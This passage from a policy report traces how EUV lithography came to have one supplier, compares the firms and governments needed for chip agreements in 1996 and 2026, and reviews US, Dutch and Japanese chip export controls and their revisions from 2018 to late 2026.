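| Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Europe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

By revenue, the United States had never done better. But four of its seven companies in 2020 (Qualcomm, Broadcom, Nvidia and Apple) had no fabs, and the American share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Europe's share fell about as sharply and Japan's fell too, while capacity shifted to South Korea, Taiwan and China. China had no measurable share in 1990, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Turning the Tide for Semiconductor Manufacturing in the U.S.* (2020), but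 had 12 percent by 2020, according to the association's *U.S. Needs Greater Semiconductor Manufacturing Incentives* (2020).

Capacity figures combine old and new nodes, so they understate how concentrated advanced production had become. China and the United States had equal shares by this measure, although China had no fab at the frontier. Taiwan's position is clearer in foundry work alone. Goldberg and colleagues put its share of all foundry wafers at about 59 percent and the American share at 4 percent.

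### How EUV came to have one supplier

Few people took EUV seriously at first. According to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024), when Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early results in 1986, his audience did not believe he had made an image by bending X-rays. That same year, AT&T's Bell Labs proposed similar work to the US government, but reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need such fine features. American national laboratories took up the research anyway, with federal money.

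That money ran out in the mid-1990s, and Intel took over the funding. Its research director, John Carruthers, saw no other way to keep shrinking transistors. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, pounded the table in anger at the proposal but agreed because Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, saw no alternative. In 1997 Intel formed a consortium called EUV LLC, whose members came to include Motorola, Micron, IBM and Intel's rival AMD. The consortium committed $250 million to three national laboratories and received the rights to the labs' inventions.

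The US government wanted the research to benefit American manufacturing and would not let the consortium license the results to Japanese toolmakers, although Nikon and Canon then led the world in lithography sales. ASML was also foreign, but it joined in 1999 after Intel pressed for its admission. In return, ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55 percent of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and share the results of a parallel European programme. A former head of EUV LLC later wrote that excluding the Japanese firms had prevented a robust competitive market in EUV.

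That is probably only part of the explanation. Nikon and Canon had their own EUV programmes, with Japanese government support, but they had also invested in other methods. Canon worked on a form of X-ray printing until 2001, and Nikon worked on electron-beam printing until 2005. ASML had been developing electron-beam machines too, but it dropped them in early 2001 to concentrate on EUV. That year it also bought SVG, the last American maker of lithography machines, after a long national security review. The purchase made ASML the largest lithography company and brought it closer to Intel, which had been SVG's customer.

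Intel tried to keep a second EUV supplier. In 2003 it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to secure Nikon's commitment to EUV. But EUV was repeatedly delayed, and chipmakers could wait because engineers found ways to print finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times. ASML estimates that a 7nm chip needs 34 lithography steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV. Toolmakers had quoted $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine in 2001, but by 2010 the price was $120 million. Canon left EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

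ASML still needed money to finish developing EUV. ASML (2012) announced on 9 July that it would sell up to a quarter of its shares to its customers, who would also pay for research on EUV and on larger wafers. Intel took 15 percent, TSMC 5 percent and Samsung 3 percent, according to IndustryWeek's *Samsung Invests in Dutch Chipmaker ASML*. VerWey counts $4 billion from Intel and $1 billion from each of the others, but ASML passed the proceeds of the share sale to its other shareholders. The new money for research came from the customers' separate contribution, which ASML put at €1.38 billion over five years.

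Three competitors had agreed to pay for a machine that all of them wanted. None had to limit its output or tell the others its prices, and the American antitrust review ended without a request for more information. The investors did not get exclusive access, and when TSMC joined, ASML said the technology would benefit the whole industry. These terms made the agreement much easier to reach than one in which each company gives something up. The investment also confirmed the dependence on a single supplier, because all three customers had funded the only toolmaker still developing EUV.

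Later in 2012, ASML agreed to buy Cymer, the Californian company that made its light source. ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013. Samsung and TSMC were the first to sell chips made with EUV, in 2019, ahead of Intel, which had started the consortium and paid the most in 2012.

### The necessary parties in 1996 and in 2026

Nobody sold AI chips as a distinct product in 1996, so the 1996 column below covers the most advanced processors and memory of the day. I reconstructed it from Bown and Wang's company rankings for 1990 and 2000, adding IBM because rankings by sales leave out companies that made chips for themselves. For 2026, Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* names the three companies still competing in advanced processors. Epoch AI, a research group, lists the suppliers of HBM and reports that TSMC makes nearly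 all leading AI chips.

| | 1996 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | Intel, IBM, Motorola, Texas Instruments, NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi, Fujitsu and others | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel as possible substitutes |
| Memory | Samsung, Hyundai, NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi, Micron and others | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Leading lithography | Nikon and Canon, with ASML and SVG behind them | ASML |
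| Governments needed to deny advanced chips to a rival | United States, Japan, South Korea and several in Europe | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Governments needed for a shared ceiling | The same | The same, and China |

In 1996 an agreement to secure supply did not need any particular processor maker in the table, because buyers had many others to turn to, even if changing designs took time. An agreement to deny advanced processors to a rival would have needed almost all of those makers, since any of them could have broken it by continuing to sell. By 2026 far fewer companies have to agree in order to deny a rival these processors, but security of supply depends heavily on each one.

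Most of the firms that dropped out were Japanese and European chipmakers. Nikon and Canon also dropped out of the most advanced lithography. Only Intel and Texas Instruments appear in the top ten for both 1990 and 2020, and Texas Instruments no longer competes in the most advanced processors. TSMC and ASML grew from minor firms to central ones. Samsung, Micron and Hyundai's chip business (now SK Hynix) kept their positions in memory chips.

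The governments that would have to agree have changed less than the companies. Japan lost its leading chipmakers and its lead in lithography, but it remains on the list because, as VerWey notes, several Japanese companies make the resist, mask materials and coating equipment for EUV. The Netherlands also remains, though because of a different company from the one that put it in the top ten in 1990. Taiwan is new to the list. It had a promising foundry business in 1996, but TSMC was still outside the top ten in 2000. China would also be new to any agreement on a ceiling, since its chip industry only began in earnest in the late 1990s. If an agreement drafted in 1996 had named the leading companies, most of them would have been the wrong ones by 2026. A list of governments would have been less out of date, although it would probably have left out both Taiwan and China.

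One comparison is enough to show that the list of necessary firms can change within thirty years, but not to predict how fast it will change next. Between 1996 and 2018, governments were mostly lowering trade barriers, and chipmakers in almost any country could buy the best machines. Those conditions helped TSMC and ASML grow, but they no longer hold for every country. Entering the industry also costs far more now, which should protect the firms on the current list, but governments have become more willing to pay that cost.

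The outcome was harder to predict than it looks in hindsight, even though every company in the 2026 column was already in business in 1996. Several of them came to depend on EUV lithography, which the people with the best information did not expect to be DUV's successor. In 1997 a task force assessed the possible successors for SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' research consortium, and ranked EUV fourth.

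## Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, 2018 to January 2025

From 2018 to January 2025, the United States used the chip industry's dependence on a few suppliers to deny advanced chips to China. It found a legal way to apply its own export rules to chips made in Taiwan. For Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, it relied mainly on persuasion, which took longer and left gaps.

### The EUV machine that never shipped

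In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer. ASML did not name the buyer, but press reports identified it as SMIC, China's largest foundry. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. Under American law, they could require a licence for foreign goods if American components made up more than 25 percent of the value, so the Commerce Department audited the machine. One of Reuters' sources said the American share was too small.

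US officials then had to ask the Dutch government to stop the sale. Defence officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block it. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June 2019. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government issued no new licence in the eight weeks when it would normally have considered a renewal.

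The EUV ban was a Dutch decision, although Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) attributes it to American rules imposed in 2019. Van Gerven writes in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure* that the United States had no formal means of stopping ASML, though it could appeal to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### Why Wassenaar could not carry the controls

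Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM in 1996, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Each government then decides for itself which exports to license. The arrangement covers lithography machines, but it did not oblige the Netherlands to refuse a particular buyer.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement add goods to its control lists by consensus, so a single member can block a change. Russia is a member, and it had little reason to approve new chip controls after Western governments cut off its supply of chips in response to its February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. COCOM, Wassenaar's predecessor, also required unanimity, but its members were all on the same side in the Cold War. Wassenaar also does not cover the whole industry, because Taiwan is not a member.

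The United States and its partners wrote separate national controls and tried to make them match. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security described its October 2022 chip control as "unilateral" and said it would adopt a multilateral control if a relevant regime agreed on one. The Dutch measure of 2023 was also national. Its title, as translated by Mayer Brown (2023), refers to equipment that is not on the European Union's common list of dual-use goods. This approach avoided a Russian veto, but it gave the partners no common text or starting date.

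### How an American rule reaches a fab in Taiwan

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company, on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Huawei could still send its designs to TSMC, because chips made in Taiwan were not American exports. The department stopped this on 15 May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

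A Taiwanese foundry might make a processor for Huawei with foreign silicon and labour in a foreign factory, but some of its machines come from American companies or from foreign ones that built them with American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip falls under American export law if a major component of the plant that made it is a direct product of American technology or software. If the foundry also knows that the chip is for Huawei, it needs an American licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

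The Huawei rule set no minimum share of American content, unlike the test that the EUV machine had passed. A single essential item was enough for the rule to apply, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei, Extends Temporary General License* (2020) explains. In *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the bureau told a company that "essential" covered any listed equipment used at any stage of production, including inspection and testing. Foundries therefore had to stop using American technology if they wanted to keep supplying Huawei.

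TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, then its second-largest customer. According to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020), it took no new orders from May and planned to end shipments after mid-September. The rule allowed chips already in production on 15 May to ship until 14 September, as WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition* (2020) explains.

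The first version applied to chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy other companies' chips. In August the bureau extended the rule to any chip that would go into a Huawei product, whoever had designed it. An industry association asked the bureau to exempt some older products, made at nodes such as 28nm and 130nm. The bureau refused, but agreed to judge chips for 4G and older phone networks case by case.

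The United States needed TSMC's compliance for these controls, not a treaty with Taiwan, and TSMC could not easily replace its American machines. When the rule appeared, the law firm Skadden (2020) warned that foreign chipmakers might, over time, buy more of their equipment from non-American suppliers.

### From one company to a whole country

On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its controls from named companies to China as a whole. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to supply China with AI chips above a performance threshold, including chips made abroad in plants that relied on American technology. It also restricted chipmaking machines, and any American goods that the seller knew were for a Chinese fab making advanced chips. American citizens and residents needed a licence to help such a fab, even if the equipment they supplied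 or serviced had no American content.

The bureau expected to refuse most applications, but it would individually judge those for fabs in China owned by companies from the United States or certain partner countries. This exception mattered to Samsung and SK Hynix, which both made memory chips in China.

The controls on machines took effect the same day. Companies complained that they had no time to prepare. The bureau replied a year later that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

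A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two speed thresholds. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), and perform at least 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*.

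Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds, so Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800. Lee (2022) reported in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that the A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, down from the A100's 600. One analyst called it a repackaged A100. The slower speed was a real downgrade for data centres that link thousands of chips, but buyers still got the A100's processing power. Nvidia had about $400 million of quarterly sales at stake. According to Fortune (2023), Nvidia made a similar adjustment to its next model, the H100.

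Any fixed threshold encourages designers to make chips that fall just below it. Such a chip may be almost as useful as one just above the threshold, but the seller can export it without a licence. The designer will also give up whichever controlled feature customers value least, which for many buyers in 2022 was connection speed.

### The Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023

If only American toolmakers stopped selling to China, Dutch and Japanese companies could take over some of their orders, which would weaken the American controls. Hogan Lovells' *New Dutch export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* mentions a widely reported deal among the three governments to restrict exports of chipmaking tools.

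Japan announced its measure on 23 May 2023, according to Global Trade Alert, more than seven months after the American rules. The Dutch government told parliament of its plan on 8 March and published the order on 30 June. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September, nearly eleven months after the American ones (Silicon Semiconductor, *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*, 2023). The order covered some of ASML's DUV machines as well as other equipment. The Dutch trade ministry expected only 24 one-off licence applications and about 20 a year after that.

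In *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the Government of the Netherlands calls the measure "country-neutral", cites national security, and does not name China as the target. China soon announced export controls on gallium and another mineral used in chipmaking, and Mayer Brown treated those controls as a possible response.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) describes how Chinese chipmakers used the delays between American export controls and those of allied countries. The Netherlands and Japan often adopted matching controls six months after the United States, or not at all. Chinese chipmakers could usually guess what the next American rule would cover, so they ordered years' worth of equipment while the allied suppliers could still ship it. Japanese toolmakers charged extra for rush orders,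 and many key suppliers came to earn well over 40 percent of their revenue in China.

Huawei is estimated to have bought almost no fab equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion worth in 2024, enough to make it the world's fourth-largest customer. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, is also estimated to have stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, though it was not. These purchases followed several rounds of controls and included some equipment that no rule covered, so they do not measure the effect of the allied delays alone.

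The allied controls also had gaps. Patel and colleagues note that Chinese buyers could still get ASML's NXT:1980, an older DUV model that can print 7nm chips. They add that neither Japan nor the Netherlands controlled re-exports, so a restricted machine could reach China through a third country. Switzerland, whose companies make vacuum parts for chipmaking machines, had no matching controls.

Chipmaking machines already in China were another problem, because they need regular servicing. In April 2024, as Fortune reported, Washington was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment sold before the Dutch controls began. The Netherlands widened its restrictions on chipmaking equipment in September 2024 and again in January 2025. That month, Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump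 to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). He also described the two countries as aligned on China.

### The revised threshold of October 2023

In its October 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the connection speed from the threshold. It had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. The new rule used two measures:

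total processing performance = trillions of operations a second × bits per operation

performance density = total processing performance / die area in square millimetres

A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second therefore scores 4,800, the same processing limit as before. The rule worked as follows for data-centre chips sold to China:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement |
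|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice, which officials could reject within 25 days |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice, which officials could reject within 25 days |

The density measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips. A designer might replace one chip scoring 4,800 with three that score 1,600 each. If each die measures 250 square millimetres, its density is 6.4 and it still needs a licence. If the designer spreads the same circuit over 600 square millimetres, the density falls to 2.7 and the chip falls outside the control, but it costs more to make because it uses more than twice as much silicon. The A800 now needed a licence because its processing performance was too high. Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China,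 the H20, fell below the new limits.

The bureau also extended the licence requirement to many countries outside China. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Officials would normally approve licences for most of these countries, unless the buyer's parent company was based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

### Memory and machines in December 2024

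*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued by the US Bureau of Industry and Security on 2 December, extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips need, and to more chipmaking machines. Companies had until 31 December to comply with these controls.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement and the deadline, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly in all. They also estimate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C AI processors. By that ratio, the month's shipments would equip about 860,000 of them. Because the press had been reporting the coming controls for months, a shorter deadline might not have prevented all of these shipments, though a matching South Korean control that took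 effect immediately could have done so.

The same rule extended the foreign direct product rule to machines. It could now cover a foreign machine because of a single essential part, such as a chip that nobody could have made without American technology. Almost any modern chipmaking machine contains chips, so such a rule might have covered the EUV machine that the 25 percent test had not.

The United States did not use the full power this gave it. Patel and colleagues note that it routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment controls, on the grounds that their governments have controls of their own. By the end of 2024, Washington therefore had less legal need for Dutch consent than in 2019, but still preferred to have it. It depended on the Dutch and Japanese governments to enforce their own licences, and a dispute could have put that cooperation at risk.

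### The Huawei dies made at TSMC

The 2020 rule relied on foundries knowing when they were making chips for Huawei. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor inside Huawei's latest AI chip. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reports that TSMC had stopped shipments to the customer involved on 11 October. Taiwan's economic ministry said the customer had dealt with TSMC since before the 2020 rule took effect, but TSMC had not told the ministry the customer's name. Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the rule took effect.

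Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million AI dies from TSMC in this way. This is an outside estimate, and they don't show the calculation. They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI processors in 2024, and think it would have shipped far fewer without the TSMC dies, because SMIC was still struggling to make its own. Even if the die estimate is well off, it suggests that the largest known breach of the controls came from a foundry that was trying to comply.

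The United States first reacted by restricting TSMC's Chinese customers. In November 2024, TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and others that it would stop making their most advanced chips, as *Further Chip Restrictions on China* recounts. According to press reports, TSMC would need explicit American permission to make chips at 7nm and below for a given customer.

A broader rule followed in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained how a customer could deceive a foundry. Under the existing guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. A customer could order a die with slightly fewer transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could also bar the foundry from examining the design file, and even with the file, the foundry might struggle to judge how fast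 the finished chip would be.

The new rule relied on facts that manufacturers could check, such as the node and the number of transistors. A foundry now needed a licence to export certain advanced processor dies to any country unless an exception applied. One exception covered designers that the US government had approved. A second covered companies based in Taiwan and certain partner countries until April 2026, if they agreed to let the foundry report information about their chips. After that, those companies would have to apply for approval. A designer could still try to deceive a foundry with false documents, but the foundry could no longer rely on the designer's word alone.

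### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the same week, the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for sales the government considered low-risk, based largely on the destination. Eighteen close partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy chips with few restrictions. Most other countries faced limits on the total computing power they could import, while China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes remained shut out.

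For most of the world, the rule would have changed US policy from denying chips to capping compute. But the United States set the cap alone and did not apply it to itself. The countries in the middle group had not agreed to their limits and received no promise that the leading AI powers would limit their own compute at any level. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody learned whether importers would have accepted the caps.

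### Did the controls slow China or pay for its substitutes?

Supporters say the controls set China back by years. The controls' clearest success was keeping EUV machines out of China. ASML never delivered the one that the Dutch had licensed in 2018, so Chinese foundries had to make their most advanced chips with DUV. Patel and colleagues, who also campaign for stricter enforcement, argue that the controls contributed to SMIC's poor yields at 7nm, and that Huawei could have made far more AI chips with free access to foreign memory. Huawei's use of TSMC supports their view, since the company would have had little reason to take the risk if Chinese fabs could have supplied as many of the same dies.

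Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which had struggled to win their business. Some of the evidence comes from the American government. In December 2024 the bureau reported that China was responding to the restrictions by funding its own toolmakers, supporting research and building alternative suppliers. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign machines, has raised $2.8 billion. Skadden's 2020 warning was about foreign chipmakers in general, but the shift came mainly in China, where companies had the least choice.

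China was subsidizing chipmaking before the controls began, so the subsidies alone do not show that the controls led China to fund substitutes. Reuters described China as already investing tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking at the time of the EUV dispute, and the bureau traces China's efforts to build an independent chip industry back decades. Critics would need to separate the additional spending caused by the controls from what Beijing would have spent anyway.

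By January 2025 the controls had kept EUV machines out of China but had failed to keep out large numbers of TSMC dies and HBM stacks. Advance notice of the controls had also helped Chinese buyers. Nobody could say how many years China had lost, partly because its companies were still using stockpiled foreign tools, dies and memory. If Chinese output of AI chips kept rising after those stocks ran out, and the fabs were using Chinese machines, the critics' case would be much stronger.

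## Licences, alliances and US–China talks, January 2025 to December 2026

Between January 2025 and December 2026 the US government reversed its published position on chip exports at least five times. It dropped a worldwide licensing rule and suspended another covering companies owned by blacklisted firms. It let exporters apply to sell China chips that it would previously have refused to license, and it eased controls on the United Arab Emirates. Then it restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. It also launched a supply-chain declaration, which had 25 signatories by August 2026, and agreed to talks with China on AI. Neither the declaration nor the talks limit anyone's chips.

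### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close partners. Companies and partner governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement (the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), which took eighteen months.

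Until then the old rule stayed in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which requirements still applied. Since November 2023, for example, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that this requirement still applied in guidance of 31 May 2026, a year after the announcement that had caused the confusion, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

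### Rare earths and a truce

Rare earths are a group of metals used in high-performance magnets, among other things. China mines 69 percent of the world's supply and refines almost 90 percent, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish research centre. China has a near monopoly on refining heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium. Ore from other countries often goes to China for processing, so opening a mine elsewhere does not end the dependence.

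China used this position after the United States tightened its Entity List. Previously, a listed company could trade through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The affiliates rule, published in the Federal Register on 30 September 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. If one listed company held 30 percent of a chipmaker and another held 20 percent, the chipmaker would need the same licences as its owners.

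The rule lasted about six weeks. The United States suspended it from 10 November 2025 in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The suspension was for one year, and the regulation already provided for the rule to return on 10 November 2026.

In September 2026 the two governments extended their truce, known as the Busan Agreement, to 10 January 2027 (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027*, 2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security then postponed the return of its Affiliates Rule to the same day (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China had banned exports of dual-use goods to 16 American organisations in April 2025 and later suspended the ban. On 9 November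 2026 its commerce ministry extended that suspension for another two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported.

The truce was probably easier to reach because neither government had to dismantle anything or trust the other to do so. It is also easy to leave, since Washington only has to let its suspension run out. The threat of renewed restrictions gives both sides a reason to keep extending the truce, but a company cannot base a decision to build a fab on a promise that lasts two months.

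The truce also affects who would have to agree. According to Elcano's analysis, some dependence on Chinese refining is likely to persist for at least a decade, even if other countries build alternatives. If that is right, until the mid-2030s an agreement to secure supply would need either China's cooperation or large stockpiles of these materials.

### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously worked from a presumption that they would refuse such sales. They would now judge each application on its merits if the chip met two limits:

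- total processing performance below 21,000
- memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second

The 2023 rule had required a licence for chips with a performance score of 4,800 or more, so officials would now consider chips up to about four times as fast.

The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American order or use foundry capacity needed for American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample of the chips before export. The buyer had to prevent unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. The new policy covered only exports from the United States, and officials would still normally refuse a licence for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China.

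The rule also capped total shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, Chinese customers could receive up to 300,000. The cap applied separately to each product, so Chinese buyers could also order AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, up to its own cap. Because each cap rose with American sales, the rule set no fixed limit on how much compute China could buy.

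Licences did not lead quickly to deliveries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites records, released by a congressional committee chairman, showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

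Elcano's analysis describes the thinking behind the sales as a "moving gap", in which China may buy a generation of chips that American companies have surpassed, and the revenue helps to pay for the next generation. According to the analysis, Washington now aims for a lead of six to eighteen months, compared with four to five years at the start of the Biden administration. The analysis also casts doubt on the argument that sales would make Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software, because those developers have shown they can move to other chips within months.

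In 2025, some members of Congress proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given US companies a legal right to buy AI chips before any went to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. The January rule nevertheless made a promise of similar priority for US buyers a condition of every H200 licence.

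### The limit on remote compute

A Chinese company can rent Nvidia processors in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet without the chips entering China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that export controls did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that position from 19 November 2026.

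Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre worldwide that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million of total processing performance. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes. Officials will judge applications case by case.

Chips just under the H200 rule's limit of 21,000 give a sense of scale:

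12,000,000 / 21,000 ≈ 571 chips

Dividing the limit by the number of bits in each operation gives a speed in trillions of operations a second. For 8-bit operations:

12,000,000 / 8 = 1.5 million trillion operations a second

At half that speed, the chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. The sixteen H100s in Scher and colleagues' estimate would need two years. But 571 chips is a small number for an AI data centre.

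The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones that share work. A Chinese company could apparently rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, though it would struggle to train one large model across them. Data centres that only run recommendation systems for shops or social media do not count towards the limit, provided someone files a report.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre must get a licence if it later rents more than the limit to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already above the limit had 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Chip suppliers must ask how a data centre checks its customers, including for Chinese ownership. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the bureau will presume that the supplier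 knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

This compute threshold serves to deny computing power to a rival. The United States set it alone and applied it to the rival's customers, while American developers can rent as much computing power as they like.

The rule's legal basis may also be weak. The bureau had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to regulate remote access. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign that US agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

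The bureau also claimed that an older rule had always required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. It advised companies that had broken that requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past projects significant but contestable. If a court rejected those assertions, some of the restrictions could disappear without any change of policy in Washington.

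### New licences for six countries

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American parents are exempt if the supplier reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. The bureau said it would consider import restrictions, tighter chip controls and other penalties for countries that tolerated evasion.

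The United States loosened and then tightened its controls on chip exports to the UAE within a few months. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE from two restricted country groups to a favoured one. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, could receive advanced chips without a licence. That status would end after 270 days unless they became "U.S. companies" or successfully applied to keep it, according to Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*. The November rule then introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to the UAE, with an exception for deals involving only approved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

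One prominent case of alleged diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for suspected smuggling and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. A listing is an administrative decision and does not require a court to find that the company broke the law.

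### Foundries and packaging companies

After Huawei obtained dies from TSMC through another customer, the January 2025 foundry rule required manufacturers to presume that advanced processors were controlled AI chips unless certain facts showed otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption. A foundry or packaging company needs a licence to send such a chip anywhere in the world unless the US government has approved its designer or the designer counts as "authorized".

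Only designers based in Taiwan and certain partner countries can be authorized. Israel is not one of those countries, and Holland & Knight expects Israeli designers to face immediate disruption unless they already have individual approval. Even an Israeli company with no Chinese customers may therefore be unable to collect its chips from a Taiwanese foundry until American officials issue a licence.

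China objected within days. Its commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry accused Washington of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law against activity abroad.

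### Five reversals in eighteen months

The table counts cases in which the US government withdrew, suspended or contradicted a position it had published.

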